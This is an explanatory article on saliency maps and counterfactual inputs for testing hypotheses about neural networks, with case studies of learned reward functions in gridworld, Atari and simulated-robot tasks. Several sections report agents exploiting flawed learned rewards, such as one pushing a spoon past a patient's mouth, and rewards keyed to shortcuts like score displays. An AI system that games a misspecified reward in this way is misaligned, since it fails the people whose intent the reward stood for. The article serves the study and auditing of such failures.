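# Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs for finding and testing hypotheses about neural networks

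## What saliency maps and counterfactual inputs are

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input affects the output of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training to fit examples. For a photograph, it is usually a heat map, bright where the output is sensitive to the pixels and dark elsewhere. A counterfactual input is one that someone builds or edits to test a specific guess about what the network computes. Researchers use both to find out which rule a network has learned, because they can't determine this from its accuracy alone.

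A trained network can be treated as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a score for each possible label. Training selects $f$ from a very large family of functions by reducing its errors on the training examples. Developers then test $f$ on held-out examples from the same source, so the test covers only the kinds of input that source supplies. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many functions that do about equally well on held-out data. They compared networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random steps in training. Networks with the same held-out performance got different results on specially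 designed tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

Sometimes the data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn markings around the lesions they thought cancerous. A rule about ink fits such photographs at least as well as a rule about the lesion, but it fails on patients whom no doctor has marked yet. Held-out accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the held-out photographs contain the same kind of markings.

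### Three ways to compute a saliency map

An attribution is a method's score for how much one part of an input, or one unit inside the network, contributes to an output. A saliency map displays the attributions in the layout of the input. The three calculations below each consider a different change to the input.

The simplest is the raw gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear scorer, where the weight on a pixel is a direct measure of how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one input $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that linear function are the partial derivatives. The map takes their size:

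$$G_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, each pixel's value in the map is the largest across its colour channels. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes every derivative at once, so the map requires one forward pass (from input to output) and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. However, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around $x$. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

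Occlusion makes larger changes. It hides one region at a time and records how far the output falls, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of attribution methods from 2020, writes as

$$R_i(x) = f(x) - f\big(x \odot (1 - m_i)\big)$$

where the mask $m_i$ is 1 on the region to hide and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Hiding a region without adding anything new is harder than it sounds. A grey square brings its own colour and edges, and Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, give the example of a grey square that makes a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They studied networks that play Atari video games, and they blurred each region instead:

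$$\Phi(x, i, j) = x \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(x) \odot M_{ij}, \qquad S_{ij}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| f(x) - f(\Phi(x,i,j)) \big\|^2$$

Here $A(x)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame and $M_{ij}$ is a soft round mask centred on position $(i,j)$, so $\Phi$ is the original frame with one blurred spot. The output $f$ is the network's list of raw scores for the possible actions. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels and makes its exact position uncertain.

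Each region needs its own forward pass. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, so one map took 256 perturbed frames instead of the 6,400 needed to score every pixel. Computation grows quickly with image size, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that pixel-by-pixel occlusion can take several hours per image. The size of the region also affects the map. When Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, slid grey squares of several sizes over the same photograph, only the bigger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

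Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

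The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, an open-source attribution library, lists the same pattern of compute requirements. For one input, the gradient needs a single forward and backward pass, integrated gradients needs one such pair per step, and occlusion needs more computation as the number of features grows.

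The three maps can differ without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, for an investor who has put \$100,000 into the first fund and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first fund and 10 for the second, which is what the investor needs to know when deciding where to put the next dollar. Occlusion and integrated gradients (from a baseline of zero) give 105,000 and 10,000, the amount of the final capital that came from each fund. The ranking of the two funds reverses even though the model is a simple linear one.

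### A worked example

Take two functions of two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}$$

The first function adds the features and caps the sum at 1, so either feature alone is enough for the full output. The second averages the features, so the full output requires both. Both functions return 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, so they would fit the training data equally well if it contained only those two inputs.

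At $(1,1)$, the features sum to 2, well past the point where $f$ levels off, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the output and the gradient is 0 for both. Occlusion also gives 0 for both, because setting either feature to 0 leaves a sum of 1 and the output stays at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to show how both methods miss features whose effect has saturated. A function that ignores its input and always returns 1 has the same two maps, so anyone who read either map as a list of what the network uses would wrongly conclude that it uses neither feature.

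Integrated gradients handles the flat part of $f$ by averaging the derivatives along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. On this line both features equal $\alpha$, so their sum is $2\alpha$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to each feature is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, so each feature scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires. For $g$ the derivative is 0.5 along the whole line, so each feature again scores 0.5. The map therefore identifies both features but doesn't show that $f$ needs only one of them while $g$ needs both.

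The gradient and occlusion maps distinguish $f$ from $g$, since both give 0.5 for $g$. But even all three maps together don't determine the function, because $q(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ has the same three maps as $f$ at $(1,1)$. There $q$ is flat, and removing one feature leaves it at 1. Along the diagonal, its derivative with respect to each feature is $2\alpha$ until $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{2}$, which integrates to 0.5.

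| Function | Gradient at (1, 1) | Occlusion at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $g = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| constant 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $q = \min(1, x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

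A single well-chosen input can distinguish functions that the maps could not. At $(1,0)$ the function $f$ returns 1 and $g$ returns 0.5, although integrated gradients did not distinguish them. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the function $f$ returns 1 and $q$ returns 0.5.

This difficulty is general. Ancona and colleagues asked whether the attributions for any group of features could always add up to the change in output from removing that group. They proved that the standard methods, including integrated gradients and single-feature occlusion, meet this condition for groups of every size only when the network behaves as a linear function. A single number per feature cannot show that two features matter jointly, or that either can substitute for the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network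 employs. A saliency map at one input can rule out some of the rules the network might be using, but it does not determine which rule the network uses.

### Counterfactual inputs

The input $(1,0)$ is a counterfactual input, which here means an input that someone builds or edits so that rival hypotheses about the network predict different outputs for it. In the skin-lesion case, the rival hypotheses are that the network responds to the lesion and that it responds to the ink. If someone erases the ink from a photograph, the score for cancer should hardly change under the first hypothesis and should drop under the second.

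An off-distribution input is of a kind that appeared very rarely or never in the training data. Many counterfactual inputs are off-distribution, because rules that agree on all the common inputs can only disagree on uncommon ones. An example would be an image of healthy skin with a surgical marking drawn on it. "Counterfactual" describes the purpose of an input, while "off-distribution" describes its relation to the training data. People disagree about how much a response to a very unnatural input can prove.

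A counterfactual explanation is an input close to a given one that changes the network's output. An optimisation procedure usually finds it by search, without needing a hypothesis. A counterfactual input, by contrast, doesn't have to change the output. Moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ leaves the output of $f$ unchanged, which is the evidence against $g$.

Both are interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one thing, with the rest held fixed as far as possible, to see what it causes. Researchers can also intervene on a network's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the output. For example, a network could compute $f$ with one hidden unit, $h = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and return $1 - h$. At the input $(1,1)$, the unit is 0. Forcing it to 1 while keeping the input the same lowers the output to 0, so the output depends on $h$. Researchers can use counterfactual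 inputs to examine what in the input sets $h$, which this intervention does not show.

Occlusion also changes the input, so it is more similar to using a counterfactual input than the names suggest. Occluding $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ means running the network on $(1,0)$, which is why the occlusion map could tell $f$ from $g$. Occluding each feature in turn was bound to include that input because there were only two features. In an image with thousands of pixels, the same procedure only hides one patch after another. It never tests, for example, a second copy of an object in the opposite corner, which someone would need a reason to try.

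Testing a counterfactual input takes less computation than any of the three maps, since it needs only one forward pass, but choosing the input takes human work. The person needs a hypothesis definite enough to predict an output, a rival that fits everything seen so far, and an input on which the two disagree. In the worked example, $(1,0)$ was quick to find because the formulas were known. Nobody has the formula for a real network, so someone has to turn "It relies on the ink" into a prediction about a particular score, then remove the ink without leaving a smear that the network might respond to. Part of this work can be reused. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, in which a program applies the same edit to a whole set of inputs and compares each original with its altered versions, but a person still has to think of the edit. The result may also eliminate only one candidate.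 For example, an output of 1 at $(1,0)$ rules out $g$ but not $f$, $q$ or the constant function.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied networks that predict the reward for an agent's actions. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, they recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses about what a network computes and counterfactual inputs to test them. They say counterfactual inputs give a more detailed understanding but take longer to construct, though they do not report measured times.

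## A case study of learned reward functions

Michaud and colleagues base this recommendation on experiments with reward functions for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number called a reward after each step. It gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more total reward. For a video game, a programmer can write the reward in a line of code, such as one point whenever the score goes up. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for good driving, so developers can instead train a network to predict the reward, using human demonstrations or people's judgements about which of two examples of behaviour is better. The agent then learns from this network, called a learned reward function, instead of from a hand-written rule.

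A learned reward function can fit the human data for the wrong reason, much as the skin-lesion network relied on ink. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a network trained on recordings of human drivers. The dashboard's brake indicator comes on whenever a driver brakes, so the network could learn to reward braking when the indicator is on. This rule fits the recordings, but the indicator is not the reason for braking, and a car trained on it would probably be unsafe.

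### Why examine the reward function directly

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes two ways this check can mislead. The agent may behave badly even though the learned reward is right, because the agent's own training failed. It may also behave well under a wrong reward. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the network has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the same agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Training an agent also takes a lot of computation, so comparing many candidate rewards this way is slow.

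Michaud and colleagues add that a reward function may be easier to understand than a policy. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud's group expects the difference in difficulty to grow, since agents will become more capable while human objectives stay about as complex as they are. Their experiments do not compare how hard rewards and policies are to interpret.

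Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos had earlier fitted decision trees to a reward function and interpreted the trees. Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps and counterfactual inputs to the reward network itself, because a simplified copy may lack the flaw that makes the original unsafe.

They also made the learning problem easier than it would be in practice. They chose environments whose true reward was already in the program code, recorded an expert policy acting in them, and trained each network by regression, adjusting it until its output was as close as possible to the true reward for every recorded step. The training data therefore contained no human errors or biases that could explain why a network learned a wrong rule. The researchers could also use the true reward to determine the correct output for any input they invented.

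Regression on true rewards removes one source of ambiguity in more realistic methods, which learn from demonstrations or comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. A network trained on true rewards from expert play still has data for only some of the possible situations, and those data don't determine its output in the others.

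### The gridworld experiment

The first task, CoinFlipGoal, takes place on a grid that the network receives as an 11 by 11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, the program places one goal block at random in the top left or the bottom right. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it covers the block, and 0 otherwise. The learned reward function $R(s, s')$ takes two images, the state $s$ before a step and the state $s'$ after it.

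The true rule uses both images. On reaching the goal, the agent hides the goal block, so the block is not visible in $s'$. The program therefore finds the goal's position in $s$ and checks whether the agent covers that position in $s'$.

Michaud and colleagues computed raw gradient maps for six transitions (pairs of before and after images). The gradient was far larger for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$. This was surprising because a network that followed the true rule should also depend on $s$. They conjectured that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise. The environment has exactly one goal block, which disappears from $s'$ only when the agent covers it, so the shortcut and the true rule agree on all the training data.

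The map showed that the network was sensitive mainly to $s'$. To reach this conjecture, a person then had to work out which rule could give the right rewards from $s'$ alone. The network might instead have returned 1 whenever the agent stood in either of the two goal corners, for example. That rule would also fit expert play if the expert rarely visited the empty corner.

To test the conjecture, the researchers built three transitions by hand. The table adds the two ordinary kinds of transition for comparison.

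| Transition | Goals left visible in $s'$ | True rule | Conjecture | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, agent elsewhere (ordinary) | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| One goal, agent has just reached it (ordinary) | 0 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | many | 1 | 0 | large negative number |

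The network's outputs for the transition with no goal and the transition with two goals both contradict the true rule and agree with the conjecture. With no goal, the output was close to 1, which rules out the hypothesis that the network returns 1 when a goal is visible in $s$ and missing from $s'$, since such a network would have returned 0. With two goals, the output was close to 0, which rules out the hypothesis that the network responds to the agent being in a goal corner, since such a network would have returned 1.

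The conjecture also failed with many goals, where it predicted an output of 0. Michaud and colleagues revised their description to say that visible goal blocks lower the output, rather than that a missing goal triggers a positive reward. The simplest such formula is $R = 1 - n$, where $n$ is the number of goals visible in $s'$. It matches the observed outputs of 1 with no goals visible and 0 with one. It gives $-1$ with two, but when the researchers later used an environment with two goals, they described the output with both visible as only slightly negative. The output may therefore fall slowly at first, or the effect of a block may depend on its position. The picture with many goals can't distinguish these explanations, because it has both extra blocks and blocks in places where the training data never had any.

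Michaud and colleagues did not report an experiment that changed $s$ alone while keeping $s'$ the same. They describe each edit as a change to the environment, which affects both images. The transition without a goal comes close to such a test if the agent ends in a goal corner, because $s'$ is then identical to the ordinary picture of success and only $s$ differs. However, their description does not specify where the agent stands. Adding extra goals to $s$ and leaving $s'$ ordinary would also have helped to check that the large negative output comes from $s'$. The small gradient for $s$ does not settle this, because a network can depend on a feature and still have a gradient of zero for it at a particular input, as the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ illustrated.

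### The score display in Seaquest

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues switched from gradient maps to occlusion maps because the relevant features are larger. In the gridworld, one pixel can be a whole object, so the gradient for a single pixel is informative. In an Atari frame, an object covers a block of pixels, and the reward may hardly depend on any one of them. The researchers applied the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to the predicted reward. They also tried integrated gradients and several other methods, which they found performed poorly on these networks, though they did not say how they judged this.

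Each network received the four latest frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and predicted a reward of 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the output was usually most sensitive to the ball. A sensible rule would be expected to track the ball, since the player is about to score when it is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the output was most consistently sensitive to the score display.

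Breakout also displays a score, and the difference comes from timing. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes in the same step as the reward. The network receives four frames at once, so it can predict the reward by detecting any change in the score pixels, without telling the digits apart. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the reward, too late to help predict it.

This explanation can be tested on frames without a score. Michaud and colleagues ran the networks they had trained with the score on the screen on versions of the games with the score removed. The Breakout network still returned 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest network's output became far noisier. Both results matched the occlusion maps. Removing the score is a counterfactual input applied to a whole game. The researchers recommend removing it from Atari games before using them to test reward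 learning, because otherwise a network can do well without learning much about the game.

The Seaquest result is better evidence for the value of saliency maps than the gridworld result. In the gridworld, someone who knew the code might have thought of the shortcut without a map. In Seaquest, the score display is a small part of a busy screen and irrelevant to how the game is played, so people are less likely to suspect it. An occlusion map covers every region, including those nobody suspects.

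### Large changes in output with little effect on the agent

Both tests showed that the learned rewards would change greatly in a slightly different environment, but agents trained on those rewards would not necessarily behave badly there. Michaud and colleagues trained new agents to check whether they would.

For the gridworld, they created TwoGoals, an environment with a goal block in both corners. The reward learned from CoinFlipGoal was wrong almost everywhere in TwoGoals. It was about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward was 1, and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet agents trained on this learned reward earned almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. The confidence intervals on the published curves reflect only the limited number of episodes used to evaluate each policy, not how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

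A short calculation explains the result. Suppose the learned reward in TwoGoals is exactly 0 on a goal and $-\varepsilon$ everywhere else, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Then it equals

$$R_{\text{learned}} = \varepsilon R_{\text{true}} - \varepsilon$$

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales all totals equally, so the best policy remains the best. Subtracting the same amount at every step also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if the task continues indefinitely. If episodes end when the agent reaches a goal, the small penalty at each step gives it a reason to get there sooner, which is desirable here.

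Subtracting a constant is a special case of potential shaping, which adds a particular kind of bonus to a reward function. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any bounded number assigned to each state, called its potential, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action. Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the bonuses add up to

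$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. As Gleave and colleagues explain, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, and the second depends only on where the agent starts. No choice of actions can affect it, so the best policy is the same as before. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every environment. For any other kind, some environment exists in which the addition changes the best policy.

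For example, a corridor might have a reward of 1 at the far end, no discounting, and a potential of $-10$ for each step of distance from the end. Each step forward then adds 10 to the reward, and each step back subtracts 10. An agent that starts three steps away gets a total bonus of 30 by any route to the end, because the gains and losses from detours cancel out. Each step's bonus is ten times the reward for reaching the goal, so a saliency map of this function would mostly highlight the agent's position before and after the step. The map would accurately show what determines the output, but that part of the function doesn't affect which route is best.

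Michaud and colleagues conclude that their techniques are conservative, in that they flag serious differences along with many harmless ones. Saliency maps give equal weight to every change in output, even though multiplying all rewards by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, while a tiny change that reverses the ranking of the two best states can change what the agent does.

The Atari results are less reassuring than the gridworld curves. The table gives the true return (the total reward in the actual game) of agents trained for 10 million steps. The last column is the second return divided by the first.

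| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Michaud and colleagues emphasise that the Seaquest reward still trained a somewhat comparable agent after they removed the score display, though the agent's return fell from 712 to 540. The Breakout agent lost a larger share of its return, which fell from 141.9 to 90.1, even though removing the score had no visible effect on the Breakout reward. Agents trained on the true reward also did much worse without the score. The games may be harder to learn without the display, or results may vary a lot between training runs. The researchers give one number per condition and no error bars, so we can't tell these explanations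 apart from the effect of a faulty reward. Any check that relies on a trained agent has the same weakness.

Potential shaping does not explain the Seaquest result either. In TwoGoals, the changed output was close to a rescaled and shifted copy of the true reward. The noisy Seaquest output is more likely a damaged version of the true reward that still contains enough information to train on.

### When a wrong reward does matter

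Michaud and colleagues describe an environment in which the learned gridworld reward would fail completely. It contains an object that removes all the goals once the agent touches it. Because the learned reward returns about 1 when no goal is visible, it would draw the agent to this object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward. They did not build this environment, but their hand-made transition without a goal supports the prediction because it shows what the agent would see after touching the object. An artificial input can thus reveal a practical danger if an agent can produce that input by its own actions.

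In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained agents that did exploit such errors. They trained reward functions on more than 52,000 comparisons between examples of simulated robot behaviour, and the learned rewards ranked between 93% and 98% of held-out pairs correctly. Agents trained on these rewards succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching a target with an arm, compared with 83% for agents trained on the true rewards. The corresponding figures were 60% and 99% for feeding a patient, and 1% and 97% for scratching an itch. The learned rewards gave higher totals to the bad policies than to the good ones, so the gap was not explained by a failure in training the agents.

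In the feeding task, most recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward increased as the signed difference between spoon and mouth fell, and kept increasing after the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues used gradient maps that kept the sign of each derivative. They found that the reward rose with one component of the arm's distance from the target instead of falling. A map of absolute values would have hidden this error. When they removed the features that had no causal role in the true reward and retrained, the agent performed much better.

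The gridworld reward gave very different numbers from the true reward, but the agent trained on it still performed well. These rewards were accurate on test data, but the agents trained on them performed badly. So neither the size of an output change nor accuracy on test data reliably predicts what an agent will do.

### Removing differences that do not affect behaviour

Michaud and colleagues suggested that better methods would take account of which reward functions are equivalent, and named EPIC as a starting point. Gleave and colleagues had introduced EPIC as a distance between two reward functions that is zero when they are equivalent. It converts each function to a standard form in which any potential shaping cancels out, then measures how closely the two forms correlate, which removes differences of scale.

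EPIC is hard to use for an audit because it needs a second reward function for comparison, and people learn rewards when they cannot write down the true one. Its guarantee is also weak. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance bounds how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, but the bound grows with the size of the reward function, which can be large even when all policies earn similar totals. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of the EPIC type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not ensure a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. Later work, such as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), continues to refine the approach.

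In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the simplest reward function equivalent to the learned one and display that instead, so they don't need a second reward function. They represent the potential $\Phi$ with a small network and train it to minimise a loss such as the average absolute reward, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. For the TwoGoals reward above, this would roughly mean adding $\varepsilon$ back at every step, so that only the goals stood out.

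On a 10 by 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave took a simple reward of 1 at a goal and disguised it with several kinds of shaping, including a random potential. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards that networks had learned from comparisons or demonstrations remained noisy and hard to read on the grid, even after processing. In a simple driving task, the processed rewards were clearer but still noisy. Since potential shaping could not account for the noise, Jenner and Gleave concluded that much of it probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards.

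Preprocessing therefore addresses one cause of misleading maps, harmless structure in the reward. It does not identify what a network has learned in place of the true rule. Equivalent rewards may also differ in practice, because shaping can make training easier or harder without changing the best policy. Jenner and Gleave proposed combining their method with saliency maps but did not test the combination.

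### How far the case study supports the recommendation

The experiments by Michaud and colleagues are clear examples of using a saliency map to form a hypothesis and an edited input to test it. In the gridworld, the test also corrected the hypothesis. More saliency maps of ordinary transitions could not easily have done this, because those transitions never contain more than one goal. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) had already recommended using saliency maps to explore hypotheses about game-playing agents and interventions to test them, though Michaud and colleagues' 2020 paper does not cite it.

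The evidence comes from a workshop paper by Michaud and colleagues, which covers one small gridworld and two Atari games. The researchers knew the true reward code, so they could recognise that low sensitivity to $s$ was suspicious. Someone auditing a reward learned from human judgements would have no such code. The researchers also chose which maps to trust, which hypotheses to pursue and which transitions to build. They do not report how many maps led nowhere or suggested something false, so the study does not show how often saliency maps lead to correct hypotheses.

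The case study also doesn't compare saliency maps with other sources of hypotheses. Someone might have found the gridworld shortcut by trying unusual images at random, or by reading the training data and asking which simpler rules would fit it. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a more recent paper on reward models for language models, instead derives candidate explanations from differences between high-reward and low-reward responses, then checks them with counterfactuals.

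The claim that counterfactual inputs take longer than saliency maps has the least support, since Michaud and colleagues timed neither technique. Drawing an extra block in an 11 by 11 image is quick, but removing the score from a game requires access to the game or a way to alter every frame. How long a test takes may depend more on how easy the environment is to edit than on which technique researchers use.

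The researchers warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. A saliency map that highlights the ball in Breakout is consistent with a sensible rule, but also with many rules that fail when the ball, paddle or bricks are in an arrangement that never occurred in expert play.

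## Controlled experiments in simulated games

A video game program stores the positions of the ball, the bricks and the player in a game state, and draws each frame from it. If an experimenter changes the ball's position in the game state, the program draws the ball only in its new position and still draws everything else correctly. The game also continues from the altered state, so the experimenter can watch what an agent does over the next thousand steps instead of reading a single output.

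Atrey and colleagues explain why this matters by tracing the causes of an agent's behaviour. The game state determines the pixels, the pixels determine the network's scores for the possible actions, and the actions over many frames make up the behaviour. Blurring or masking a region changes the pixels but not the state, so it can produce a frame that the game would never draw. But explanations of agents are usually about things in the state, such as tunnels and enemies. Atrey and colleagues therefore edited the state itself, using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable settings for these things.

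### From saliency maps to claims that can fail

They first surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence.

One of those three claims rested on more runs of the unmodified game. Annasamy and Sycara changed the game to test the other two. They suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised a route, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. When they inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships.

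Atrey and colleagues complain that many of the other claims are impossible to falsify. Their example is a Seaquest agent that had supposedly noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This is a little harsh, since the claim does suggest a test: replacing the diver with an enemy should leave the agent's action unchanged. But the paper that made the claim did not state any such prediction. To make researchers do so, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

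> {concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For Breakout, the template gives the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through the wall and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. The template separates an observation about the saliency map, a hypothesis about the network, and a prediction about play, any of which can be wrong while the others are right.

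They also sort interventions by what changes along with the pixels.

| Intervention | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | unchanged | unchanged | adding faint noise designed to alter the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | unchanged | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | teleporting the player to a new position |

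In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention changes more than its target. Most saliency methods distort the input, but testing a claim about tunnels or enemies requires a semantics-preserving change. Whether a change qualifies depends on the claim. Sliding a tunnel sideways keeps the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball, so the edit is fat-handed if the agent's rule depends on that distance.

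A negative result is hard to interpret. Suppose someone moves the tunnel and the bright spot on the saliency map does not follow. The map may have missed something that the network uses. The agent may never have learned a general concept of a tunnel, in which case the person misinterpreted an accurate map. Or the edit may have changed something else that the agent relies on.

### Bricks, scores and enemies

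Atrey and colleagues trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. They made gradient maps, blur-based occlusion maps, and object maps, which are made by covering one whole object with the background colour.

**Moving the bricks in Breakout.** In Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout network, the part that estimates future reward became more sensitive to the far left of the wall within about 20 frames and stayed that way for the next 70. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". If an agent aims at tunnels in general, its saliency should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and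 paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear. They concluded that the saliency depended on location, not just on the presence of a tunnel.

This result counts against the claim about tunnels in general, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because Atrey and colleagues measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. The map would be wrong if the agent had steered the ball into the moved tunnel while the map showed little saliency there, but right if the agent had ignored the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned policy should respond the same way to states that mean the same thing, but an agent that always digs in the same corner has no reason to learn this. A tunnel elsewhere may also be so unfamiliar that it disrupts the network in other ways. One could check this by training a second agent on games with tunnels in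 many places and moving the bricks again.

**Changing the score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, much like the score display in Seaquest. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to tell how far the game has progressed and look up the next move. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
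- replacing it every 5 to 20 steps with a random number from 1 to 200;
- fixing it at one value from 0 to 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of play. Total reward differed from the original game under all four changes, typically because the agent died early, and the size of the loss varied. The saliency of the score stayed close to its values in the original game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neighbouring steps of a game are not independent observations, so the p-values mean little. Even the largest correlation accounts for about 7.5% of the variation. Part of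 that correlation may come from the scoring procedure, which froze the reward and set saliency to zero once an agent had died.

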